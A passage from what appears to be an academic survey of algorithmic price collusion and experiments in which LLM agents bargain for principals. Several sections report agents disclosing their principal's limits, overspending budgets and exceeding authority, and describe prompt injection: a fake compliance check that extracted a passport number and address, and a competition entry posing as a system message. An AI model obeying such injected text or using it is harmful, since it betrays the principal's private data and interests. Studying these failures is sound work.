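Π has dropped out of the formula, so the condition is the same whether the sellers hold the price at $45 or at $70. We can use it to check whether a high price can last, but not to predict which high price the sellers will reach, or whether they will reach one at all. Selling at $40 every week is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are.

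### The effect of speed

A seller who undercuts has the market to itself only until the others react. If r is the yearly interest rate and Δ the time between price changes in years, the discount factor per round is

δ = e^(−rΔ)

Shorter rounds bring δ closer to 1. Since n sellers can collude only if n is at most 1/(1 − δ), an interest rate of 10% gives these limits:

| Time between price changes | Discount factor per round | Most sellers that can collude |
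|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.905 | 10 |
| One month | 0.992 | 120 |
| One day | 0.99973 | about 3,650 |
| One hour | 0.99999 | about 87,600 |

Nobody expects 3,650 sellers to collude, because they would have to settle on the same high price without talking, notice when one of them cut it, and keep out newcomers attracted by the profits. The calculation shows that once sellers can reprice every day, impatience no longer stops them from colluding, so these other obstacles have to.

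The formula assumes that sales are spread evenly over time. If a hospital buys a year's supply of gloves in one order, a supplier who undercuts wins the whole year's profit before anyone can respond, and repricing every second makes no difference. As in bargaining, the risk that dealings will end also lowers the discount factor. If the product has a 1% chance each day of becoming obsolete, then with daily price changes the limit drops from about 3,650 sellers to 97.

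The calculation also assumes that all sellers react at the same speed and that their pricing programs give proper weight to future profits. Real retailers differ in speed, and some programs do not weigh future profits properly. In the simulations of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient LLM agents priced high, while pairs of myopic ones did not.

### When sellers see only noisy signals

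The discussion so far has assumed that each seller sees every price cut and knows who made it. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct. It separates three changes that a simple model treats as one: a lower interest rate, a shorter time before each partner can act again, and a shorter delay before information reaches them. All three have the same effect when monitoring is perfect. When it is imperfect, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but if the rate is already low, faster action and faster reporting make cooperation harder.

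*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) models two firms that make the same product, such as an industrial chemical, and decide how much to produce. Neither firm can see the other's output, but both see the market price, which falls when total output rises and also moves at random. To keep the price up, the firms hold back output and start a price war if the price drops below a cutoff.

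Their numerical example sets the price at 1 minus total output, plus noise, with no production costs. If the firms compete, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9 a year on average. If they share the monopoly output, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8. A firm that cheats on this arrangement does best by producing 3/8, which lowers the average price from 0.5 to 0.375. Noise gives a full year's average price a standard deviation of 0.03, so the drop is more than four standard deviations and hard to miss. A single day's average price has a standard deviation of about 0.57, so the same drop is only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

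A firm that can change its output every day also gains less from each round of cheating, which makes cheating easier to deter, but the information gets worse faster than the gain shrinks. That gain falls in proportion to Δ, the length of the round. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that the chance of a false alarm in each round, which sets off a price war although nobody cheated, falls only about as fast as the square root of Δ. When rounds are already short, making them 100 times shorter therefore produces close to ten times as many false alarms per year. As Δ approaches zero, price wars wipe out everything the firms gain by colluding.

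The effect is already strong at moderate speeds. With an interest rate of 10% and 100 moves a year, each firm can earn at most 1.5% more than the competitive profit, compared with 12.5% more under full collusion, so the profit gain is at most 0.12.

An agreement to judge the price only once a year would break down if the firms could still move quickly. After six months of high prices, a price war at the end of the year is unlikely, so each firm can safely produce more. After six months of low prices, both would cut back to avoid the war. Each firm can foresee that the other will bear part of the cost of cutting back, so it produces too much from the start.

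Side payments don't help either, because the price reveals only total output. Suppose the firms take turns as monopolist, and a low price extends the monopolist's turn because it suggests that the idle firm has been producing in secret. The monopolist can then prolong its own turn by overproducing to push the price down. Any payment that discourages one firm from cheating gives the other a reason to cheat. However, Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that payments between the firms can sustain full collusion if each firm's capacity is no larger than the monopoly output, because the firm whose turn it is then cannot overproduce.

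The makers of lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem in a cartel that the FBI recorded on videotape. They first tried to hold a target price. When the price fell, the European firms blamed the American company ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but nobody could prove it from the price alone. The cartel then had a trade association collect each firm's output every month. These reports were slower than price information, but they showed how much each firm had produced. A firm that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

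The kind of signal also matters in the model of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, where information arrives as separate events instead of a steady stream. If an event is a sign of cheating, such as a customer reporting a secret discount, some collusion can survive however fast the partners act. If the events are signs of good conduct, the partners have to punish each other whenever no event occurs. Cooperation then collapses when rounds are very short, because nearly every round passes without an event.

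Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the theory in the laboratory in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*. Participants repeatedly chose output and saw noisy prices, and the experimenters varied how long participants had to wait before changing their output. When prices were noisy, being able to change output sooner no longer helped participants collude. This supports the main point that speed is not an advantage in itself, though people in a laboratory probably respond to noise less systematically than the firms in the model.

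### Posted prices and private deals

Online shops with posted prices resemble the case in which speed helps collusion. A program can read prices from a rival's page, so it knows when a price has been cut and who cut it. A price cut is also a distinct event that is easy to tell from noise. The impossibility result of Sannikov and Skrzypacz requires information that arrives continuously and depends only on total supply, and neither is true of posted prices. Online shops share only the result's assumption that sellers can react quickly, and when sellers have good information, quick reactions make collusion easier.

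Cheating is harder to detect when AI representatives negotiate deals in private. If one dealer's agent sells a bicycle for $58, the other dealer sees only that its own bicycle didn't sell, which happens in half of all weeks even when nobody cheats. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, studied firms whose prices are private but whose sales are public, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. They found that punishing everyone equally after lopsided sales cannot sustain any collusion in such markets. Punishments that single out the firm that sold too much can work, but they require reliable sales figures.

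Buyers' agents may partly undo this secrecy. An agent that tells the second dealer "I have an offer of $58" to get a better price for its principal also reveals the first dealer's price cut to the only party that could punish it. The report is not very reliable, since the agent might have invented the offer. But if thousands of agents quote rival offers within seconds and can attach proof, private deals will become nearly as visible as posted prices.

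The risk of collusion through fast reaction is therefore greatest where sellers post prices that everyone can read. Moving to private haggling would make this kind of collusion harder, even if the haggling were faster.

### High prices without threats

Each of these models relies on punishment, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that prices can stay high even if neither seller's program contains a threat. A regulator who banned programs that punish price cuts therefore might not keep prices down. Quanta Magazine covered this line of research for general readers in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (October 2025).

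In the model, two sellers compete for one buyer in each round, and the cheaper one makes the sale. The first seller uses a learning algorithm with a *no-regret* guarantee, which compares its profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, given the prices its rival charged. Whatever the rival does, the algorithm's average profit per round falls short of that benchmark by an amount that shrinks to zero over many rounds. Many standard learning methods have this property, and it seems reasonable for a seller to want it.

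The second seller's strategy is *non-responsive*, meaning it ignores what the first seller does. Suppose the second bicycle dealer picks a price at random each week, with every price between $40 and $70 equally likely. If the first dealer asks p, it makes the sale with probability (70 − p)/30 and then earns p − 40. Its expected profit is highest at $55, where it sells half the time and earns an average of $7.50 a week, so its algorithm learns to ask about that price. The second dealer sells whenever its random price is below $55, and earns an average of $3.75 a week. The buyer pays an average of $51.25, compared with about $40 under competition.

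The second dealer can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Put the prices on a scale where $40 is 0 and $70 is 1, and suppose that the chance of the second dealer asking more than p is 1/(ep) for any p from 1/e up to 1, where e is about 2.718. The first dealer then earns p × 1/(ep), or 1/e, at every price in that range. Since all these prices are equally profitable, a tiny adjustment by the second dealer is enough to make the algorithm settle just below 1. The second dealer now makes the sale whenever it asks less than that, and its average profit is

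∫ p × 1/(ep²) dp = 1/e, with p running from 1/e to 1

The average price is the sum of the two profits, 2/e, or about 0.74. In the bicycle example, the second dealer asks the full $70 in 37% of weeks and picks a price between $51 and $70 in the rest. The learning algorithm sets its price just under $70. The buyer pays about $62 on average, and each dealer earns about $11 a week, not much less than the $12.50 each would earn by colluding at $65.

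Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They also proved a more general but much weaker result. If one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the second uses any strategy that earns it at least as much as picking prices uniformly at random, the average price stays above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, and both sellers benefit. The guaranteed fraction is small, and the second seller is sure of only 6/625 of the monopoly profit, or about 1%. The claim that prices come close to monopoly levels therefore rests on the numerical results for a second seller that chooses its random prices well.

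The first seller's algorithm can meet a stricter standard called *no swap regret*, which also rules out any lasting gain from a rule such as "whenever you asked $60, ask $58 instead". Such an algorithm and the best fixed set of random prices form an approximate Nash equilibrium, which means that neither seller would gain much by switching to another algorithm, even one that uses threats.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices eventually fall to the competitive level if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms. Their upper bound on the number of rounds this takes grows with k^(3k), where k is the number of possible prices. For 20 prices, k^(3k) is about 10^78. Actual algorithms may reach the competitive level much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will within the life of a business.

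The model also makes favourable assumptions. The buyer will pay any price up to the limit of 1. There are only two sellers, and each can see exactly how the other chooses its prices, including the probabilities. If a third seller undercut them both, neither could count on selling at a high price.

### Whether to call this collusion

Economists such as Joseph Harrington and Emilio Calvano use the word "collusion" only for high prices that depend on a scheme of reward and punishment. In their view, if prices are high without such a scheme, some seller must be failing to maximise its profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a counterexample, an equilibrium with high prices in which both sellers maximise profit and neither program encodes a threat. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to be wider.

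Other researchers already use a wider definition of collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024, since updated) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any supracompetitive price that algorithms produce, on the grounds that the price is what harms consumers. It also reports Jason Hartline's 2026 argument that some of these outcomes are better described as unilateral non-competitive behaviour.

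It is debatable whether the model is free of threats. The second dealer could take every sale by asking slightly less than the learning algorithm, and it holds back only because the algorithm would soon respond with a lower price. A dealer who has worked this out is taking the rival's reaction into account, much as in tacit collusion. But the algorithm would cut its price because that is more profitable, as any competitor would, and not to punish the dealer. A dealer who picks prices at random, without considering the rival, will also keep prices up.

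It therefore seems clearer to call the result a supracompetitive price, and to keep "tacit collusion" for prices that sellers maintain by punishing cuts. The two need different remedies, since a ban on programs that retaliate would not affect either dealer here. Hartline and colleagues, and separately Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner, have proposed testing pricing programs for swap regret, and prices are competitive if both sellers pass. The learning algorithm would pass, but the second dealer would fail because in hindsight it could have earned far more by asking a little less than its rival every week. A regulator who acted on that result would penalise a seller for not cutting its prices, although the seller had made no agreement and threatened nobody. Many people would see this as price control instead of competition law.

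Sellers can also end up with high prices because their software misestimates demand. Suppose two shops run the same program, which tries higher prices at both on the same days. Each shop loses few customers on those days because the other is also more expensive, so the program underestimates how much customers care about price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe 2021 work by Karsten Hansen and colleagues in which identical algorithms never learn that undercutting is profitable, because they always change prices together. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies a related failure, in which sellers estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the best price according to that model.

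### Two sellers who ask the same model

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, studied a version of this problem in which two sellers ask the same LLM what to charge. Each seller can set a high price or a low one. In their main example, a seller's profit depends on both prices as follows:

| | Rival's price high | Rival's price low |
|---|---|---|
| **Own price high** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Own price low** | 3.5 | 2 |

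This is another prisoner's dilemma. A low price always earns 0.5 more than a high one, so in a single round both sellers choose it and earn 2 instead of 3.

The model has two parameters. The *propensity*, θ, is the probability that the LLM is in a high-price mode in a given round. Otherwise it is in a low-price mode, and the mode is the same for both sellers. The *output fidelity*, ρ, is the probability that the advice a seller receives matches the mode. It ranges from 0.5, where the advice is a coin toss, to 1. If ρ is 0.85 and the LLM is in high-price mode, each seller independently has an 85% chance of being told to charge the high price. Each seller follows its advice without knowing what the other was told.

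From time to time, the LLM's developer retrains it on the results. If sellers who charged the high price earned more on average than those who charged the low one, retraining increases θ. If they earned less, it reduces θ. With θ at 0.5, the averages work out like this:

| Output fidelity | Average profit after "high" advice | Average profit after "low" advice | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
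| 0.70 | 2.37 | 2.63 | θ falls |
| 0.85 | 2.62 | 2.38 | θ rises |

At the higher fidelity, a seller told to charge the high price usually has a rival who was told the same, and both do well. The sellers get different advice more often at the lower fidelity, and the one charging the high price then loses customers to the other.

The high price looks better at a fidelity of 0.85 only because the two sellers' advice is correlated. A seller who got "high" advice and ignored it would have earned 3.12 instead of 2.62. Retraining doesn't account for this because it compares what sellers earned after each kind of advice, not what a seller would have earned by doing the opposite. Without threatening anyone or planning ahead, the LLM learns that high prices go with high profits, which is true on average as long as both sellers keep following its advice.

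Cao and Hu write r for the relative profitability of the high price, which is 1.5 in this example, and show that the long-run result depends on whether the fidelity exceeds a critical value:

ρc = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

For r = 1.5, this threshold is about 0.789. When fidelity is below it, θ always falls towards zero. When fidelity is above it, the result depends on where θ starts. At a fidelity of 0.85, θ falls to zero if it starts below 0.154 and moves to 0.846 if it starts higher. In the second case, the LLM ends up recommending the high price about 74% of the time, and the profit gain is also about 0.74. θ stops short of 1 because, once nearly all advice is "high", the rare seller who is told "low" usually faces a rival charging the high price and earns 3.5, which makes the low price more attractive again. Cao and Hu point out that the occasional low prices would make the pattern harder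 to detect. At a fidelity of exactly 1, the two sellers always get the same advice, and θ rises to 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1.

Businesses have good reasons to want high fidelity. A firm that sets prices with an LLM will often lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is, to get consistent and explainable answers. In this model, that ordinary precaution can move the market from low prices to high ones.

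Infrequent retraining has a similar effect. When the LLM learns from only a few rounds at a time, chance results may push θ below the threshold under which it falls to zero. Larger batches average out this noise. Cao and Hu simulated 20 markets for each batch size, with a fidelity of 0.85 and θ starting at 0.5. Prices ended up high in 15% of markets when the LLM was retrained after every round, 70% with batches of four rounds, 95% with 16 and 100% with 64. They argue that real batches are very large, because developers release major new models only every six to twelve months. If θ started below 0.154, however, larger batches would make low prices more certain.

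Adding noise to the advice is only a partial remedy. Even when θ has fallen to zero, the LLM recommends the high price by mistake with probability 1 − ρ. At a fidelity of 0.70, that happens 30% of the time, and the sellers' profit gain is still about 0.30. This is much better for buyers than 0.74, but it isn't the competitive result.

The assumption about retraining is the hardest to match to real markets. It requires the developer to collect many sellers' prices and profits and to adjust the model based on which prices were profitable. Cao and Hu cite policies under which Google, Anthropic and xAI can use customers' conversations for training, but the Anthropic policy is part of its consumer terms, and a retailer's pricing system would more likely run under a commercial contract. Even if a developer has the data, training on conversations is very different from rewarding the model for its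 users' profits. Without such retraining, θ stays where the original training left it. Two sellers who use the same LLM may still get the same high price from it, but nothing pushes that price up over time.

The sellers are also unusually passive. Cao and Hu treat a seller that sometimes ignores the advice as another source of noise, which lowers the effective fidelity. But a seller that compared its results would find that it always earns more by charging the low price, so it would not deviate at random. Real sellers also tell the LLM about their costs, past sales and competitors, so two sellers may well get different advice from the same model. Cao and Hu expect opposing effects with more than two sellers. At least one seller is more likely to get low-price advice and take customers from the rest, but the shared model also influences more of the market.

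In June 2026 Cao and Hu revised the paper and retitled it *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, dropping the word "collusion". The new abstract adds that sellers who use different AI providers push the market towards competition. Using different providers may help less than this suggests because, as the original version noted, providers train their models on much of the same public text and sometimes on each other's output. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found a related harm that can arise without retraining on profits. When firms set a separate price for each customer using algorithms built on similar data or models, their predictions about that customer are correlated, and consumers do worse as the correlation rises.

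## Experiments in which language models bargain

When researchers set the payoffs for both sides of a negotiation, they know each side's reservation price, so they can calculate the surplus that two LLM agents could have created and compare it with what the agents achieved. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that early tests, such as LLM-Deliberation in 2023 and NegotiationArena in 2024, mostly had no theoretical optimum to compare against.

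### A supply contract with a known best outcome

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu had LLM agents bargain over a wholesale contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. The contract sets a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, with messages in ordinary language. If they don't reach a deal, both earn nothing.

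Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 units and a standard deviation of 10. An order of 80 units then brings in about $4,561 and costs $2,400 to make. The surplus is $2,161, and no other quantity produces more. If the agents agree on 60 units, the surplus falls to about $1,795. If they agree on 80 units for $4,300, they create the full surplus, but the buyer's agent keeps only $261 of it. At $4,700 the buyer loses $139 and would have been better off without a deal, which Liang and Xu call an irrational agreement. With a discount factor of 0.9, even the best possible contract loses 19% of its value if the agents reach it in round three instead of round one.

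In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with the private-information equilibrium. Each model bargained against a copy of itself.

| | Deals reached | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share after discounting | Irrational agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagship models** | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| **Mid-tier models** | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
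| **Baseline models** | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| **Equilibrium** | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The flagship models created almost all of the surplus, but they took longer, and after discounting they did no better than the baseline models. This result depends on discount factors between 0.4 and 0.9 per round, which are severe for agents that exchange offers within seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. The figures would be more realistic for a firm whose manager must approve every offer.

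The extra rounds came partly from poor opening offers. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two possible levels of average demand, 40 and 80. An order of 60 units wastes about $366 in either case. In the equilibrium, the seller instead opens with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low, and the buyer's counteroffer closes the deal in the second round.

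Irrational agreements were concentrated in two older models that do not reason before they answer. GPT-4o-mini was involved in such agreements in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model that does reason. Every agent had instructions to refuse a contract that would lose money. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer's agent agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in. To check for a loss, a buyer's agent has to estimate uncertain sales, whereas a seller's agent only has to multiply the quantity by $30. An ordinary program could do both calculations before a contract becomes binding.

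### Whether agents serve their principals

A representative should do more than avoid a loss. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, also expect an agent to protect its principal's private information, hold its position under pressure and decline requests the principal did not authorise. It must do this without becoming so defensive that it refuses the principal's own requests.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests such duties with a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Each of 17 models with downloadable weights went through 1,435 scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and private sales. The agent could accept a good offer by itself, had to ask the principal about a middling one, and could never accept one below the principal's limit. The agent also needed consent to share some documents. The other side was a program with fixed rules. If the agent revealed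 the principal's limit, the program offered exactly that amount and did not change its offer.

An episode counted as a success if the agent reached the right outcome and did not breach the limit, act without authority or disclose a confidence. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. A hand-written program succeeded 92% of the time using only the information available to the agents, plus some knowledge of how the test labels its documents. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach.

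Liu's test counts different failures from the supply-chain study, where the flagship models' record looks much better. Of the 17 models in Liu's test, 15 accepted a deal beyond the principal's limit in only 1% to 6% of episodes. Models told the other side the limit far more often, in 2% to 80% of episodes. One agent, asking for a credit on an internet bill, proposed $165, added that its client needed at least $145, and got $145. In the supply-chain study, both sides already knew the seller's cost, so the seller's agent had no such secret to keep.

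To measure how much disclosure worsens a deal, Liu also edited an agent's first message to include one sentence stating the limit. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal available to a faithful agent, the sentence lowered two models' scores by about 0.3 in negotiations that would otherwise have ended in a deal with the limit undisclosed. That loss is close to a worst case, because current LLM agents often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. The breach rates may also be higher than those of the best agents now on sale, because Liu tested no leading commercial model and ran the models with their reasoning switched off or set low.

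The other side could also plant instructions in its messages, a technique known as *prompt injection*. In one case, it disguised a request for the account holder's passport number and home address as an automated compliance check, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. Depending on the model, agents obeyed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. False urgency and invented legal limits had almost no effect on average.

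When a principal tightened the limit partway through a negotiation, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. For example, if a seller raises her minimum price for a bicycle from $40 to $50 during bargaining, her agent could still sell it for $45.

Spending limits caused a different problem in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Nine models bought and sold 50 real products, from electronics to houses, with five budgets for each product. Every model was paired with every other model and with itself, as both buyer and seller, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its budget, and the seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost.

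The rate of purchases over budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and whose agent bought it for $900. No model exceeded a budget at or above the retail price. Agents overspent when budgets were tight, including some deliberately set below the seller's cost, in which case the agent should have walked away. Ordinary shoppers set impossible budgets less often, so their agents would probably overspend less often. Some weaker agents kept haggling until the 30-round limit even after the seller had named a final price.

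Generous budgets led to overpayment. Some buyers' agents disclosed their budget when asked, although they had been instructed not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer's agent accepted. Even without such disclosure, agents with larger budgets tended to accept the first offer they could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. A buyer who enters $100 for the bicycle to be safe may therefore pay more than one who enters $70.

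### Whether stronger models win

Zhu and colleagues found large differences between models. OpenAI's o3 won the biggest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while GPT-3.5 did worst overall. In a separate test of six Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally got better prices in both roles.

Buyers with weaker agents paid about 1% to 2% more than when DeepSeek-R1 bargained against itself, and sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' figure is a drop in sale price, although Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. The wholesale cost stays the same, so profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive houses largely determine these figures.

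A model can negotiate high discounts without earning the most in total. The strongest bargainer, o3, closed fewer deals than average as a seller, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned more overall.

Liang and Xu found a similar advantage between two models from the same company. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. The stronger model held out for 0.43 rounds longer.

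When models from different companies bargained, however, capability was a poor predictor of which one got more of the surplus. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Gemini's first offer claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen tended to respond with a small markup over cost.

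A model's bargaining habits can be hard to see when it negotiates with a copy of itself. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, mostly because the model is a weak seller. Two copies of Gemini split the surplus 54 to 46 because their aggressive openings offset each other. A firm that tests a model only against itself therefore learns little about how the model will do against a supplier's agent from another company.

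*LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and found that better models did not bargain better. The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, who included GPT-3.5 and models small enough to run on a phone. Differences in basic competence are smaller among the four leading models, and bargaining habits may outweigh them. *LLM Rationalis?* also found that people adapted to their bargaining power, while the models kept returning to fixed points near one end of the range of possible prices.

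Liang and Xu found that the models also failed to adapt to differences in patience, staying too close to an even split. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13% of the surplus, but LLM buyers got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, the equilibrium share was 91%, but LLM buyers got 71%. A patient principal would therefore get less than the equilibrium share from such an agent, though an impatient one might be glad of the habit.

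*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several LLMs and purpose-built statistical programs in the same bargaining games. The statistical programs made aggressive offers that the other players often refused, but they still gained the most. People and LLMs had similar total gains but used different strategies, with the LLMs trading more cautiously.

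### What instructions change

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on instructions, an MIT Sloan competition with 180,098 negotiations. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Some negotiations were only over a price, such as that of a used chair. Others were over rental or employment contracts with several issues, where each side could concede on those that mattered less to it. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness).

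Across all negotiations, warmer agents gained more for themselves because they reached more deals, and they left the other side more satisfied. But in the multi-issue negotiations, they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents did. Dominant agents got better terms in the deals they reached, but they failed to agree more often.

The value of this trade-off depends on the disagreement point. Suppose a warm agent sells the bicycle for $50 nine times in ten and a dominant one sells it for $60 four times in ten. With a reservation price of $40, the warm agent gains an average of $9 and the dominant one $8. If the seller can gain $5 from another buyer when a negotiation fails, the averages become $9.50 and $11. A principal with good alternatives might reasonably prefer the agent that fails more often. This could also help explain why aggressive programs did well in *Strategic Tradeoffs*,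 since a player who refuses an offer probably loses little in a game with several players and repeated offers.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible, and it did well. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation, and hid this analysis from the other side.

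Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. In a message made to look like a system message, it asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final, and said the answer would stay hidden. This worked well for claiming value, but the entry ranked in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction. Vaccaro and colleagues counted satisfaction in the final ranking, so a competition judged on money alone would have rewarded the trick more.

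The competition found an association between warm instructions and good results, but it did not assign warmth at random, and people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The agents also never met again, so they could not retaliate for earlier negotiations, and the results are weak evidence about suppliers who negotiate every month.

Liang and Xu tested instructions more directly by changing one element at a time. When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, they still reached a deal 96.4% of the time and created 92.8% of the possible surplus, slightly less than before. The differences between companies mostly persisted. Friendly language probably matters less when each offer is a pair of numbers and both sides know the payoff formulas.

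The discount factor in the instructions, which represents patience, had a larger effect on each side's share. Patience, model tier, level of demand and who proposed first together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. The rest of the variation had other causes, including chance and differences between companies.

A principal can also give an agent a discount factor that differs from the principal's own. With a true discount factor of 0.9, sellers did best on average by giving the agent the true figure, whichever of the nine models they used. For buyers, five of the nine models did better with a lower figure. GPT-4o-mini gained an average of $278 when told 0.7, perhaps because it stopped holding out for terms it could not get. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which makes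 the gains look somewhat larger than a principal could expect. They also told both agents both discount factors, whereas in a real negotiation the other side would have little reason to believe an agent's claim about its own patience.

Formal rules for messages can help weaker models bargain. Albayaydh and Zhao had two small Llama models divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preferences. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers creates 400 points of value, while splitting both goods equally creates 300, or 75% of the maximum. They ran 30 trials per model under each of three conditions: free conversation, a fixed message format, and the same format with a program that checked each message before delivery.

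When the agents reached a deal in free conversation, they achieved about 75% of the maximum, no better than an even split would in this example. The fixed format raised this to 76% for the smaller model and 84% for the larger one. Checking the messages made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but had little effect on the average. These agents wasted far more value than those in the supply-chain study. They were weaker models and had to find out what the other side wanted, while Liang and Xu gave both agents the payoff formulas.

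Part of the format's apparent benefit came from faulty measurement. An early version of the software counted only 70% of the smaller model's free conversations as ending in agreement. After a correction and a new run, the figure was 90%. Albayaydh and Zhao then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements the software had missed, one of them because the word "accept" was not on its own line. In a harder task, three agents had to agree on how to share five jobs, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded.

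Telling an agent to be loyal may not be enough. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a checklist of its duties, its success rate did not change significantly. Instructions adapted from Li and Shi's work reduced breaches, but the share of episodes that ended in agreement fell from 59% to 26%, and overall success fell by seven percentage points. A program that blocked unauthorised acceptances eliminated nearly all of them but did not prevent disclosure, because it did not check the agent's messages. Liu tried these remedies on only one model, and a stronger one might make better use of the checklist.

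### Instructions that leave things out

In most of these experiments, the researchers decide what the principal wants and tell the agent. Liang and Xu's agents receive the production cost, the resale price, the possible levels of demand and both discount factors. The bicycle's owner, by contrast, writes only "at least $40, by Sunday". She might accept $35 from a neighbour's child, or refuse $60 from someone who wants her to ship it, but she may not think of either case until it comes up.

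Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, let people write the instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents in an experimental market, and compared the results with direct negotiations between people. Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though the agents shared a model. The researchers matched each agent with many counterparties to separate the effect of the person who wrote its instructions from the effect of its opponent. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more.

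Some people were also better than others at getting an agent to pursue their aims, a skill that Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency". They warn in their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), that this could become a new source of inequality. The inequality could persist even if everyone had the same model.

An agent can fill some gaps in what it knows about its owner's wishes by asking. In Liu's test, the simulated principal answers at once and never contradicts itself, and asking takes the agent only one turn. A real owner may be asleep when the offer arrives, or may need to see the buyer's message before she knows what she wants. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes three ways to divide the work: the AI proposes and the person decides, the person proposes and the AI criticises, or the AI decides while the person watches. In the first two, the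 owner can still work out her wishes as offers come in. If the AI decides, she has to state them beforehand or be ready to step in before a deal binds her.

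## Trial markets with an AI agent on each side

In most bargaining experiments, the researchers decide who deals with whom. In trial markets, agents must find their own trading partners, so these markets also test whether agents can find worthwhile deals. For example, an agent selling someone's used bicycle must find the one buyer who would pay $70 among people who want a tent, a sofa or nothing, while other sellers' agents look for the same buyer.

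### Deals too small to haggle over

*Transaction costs* are the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs largely explain what firms do for themselves and what they buy from others. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents could do jobs like negotiating terms and writing contracts very cheaply.

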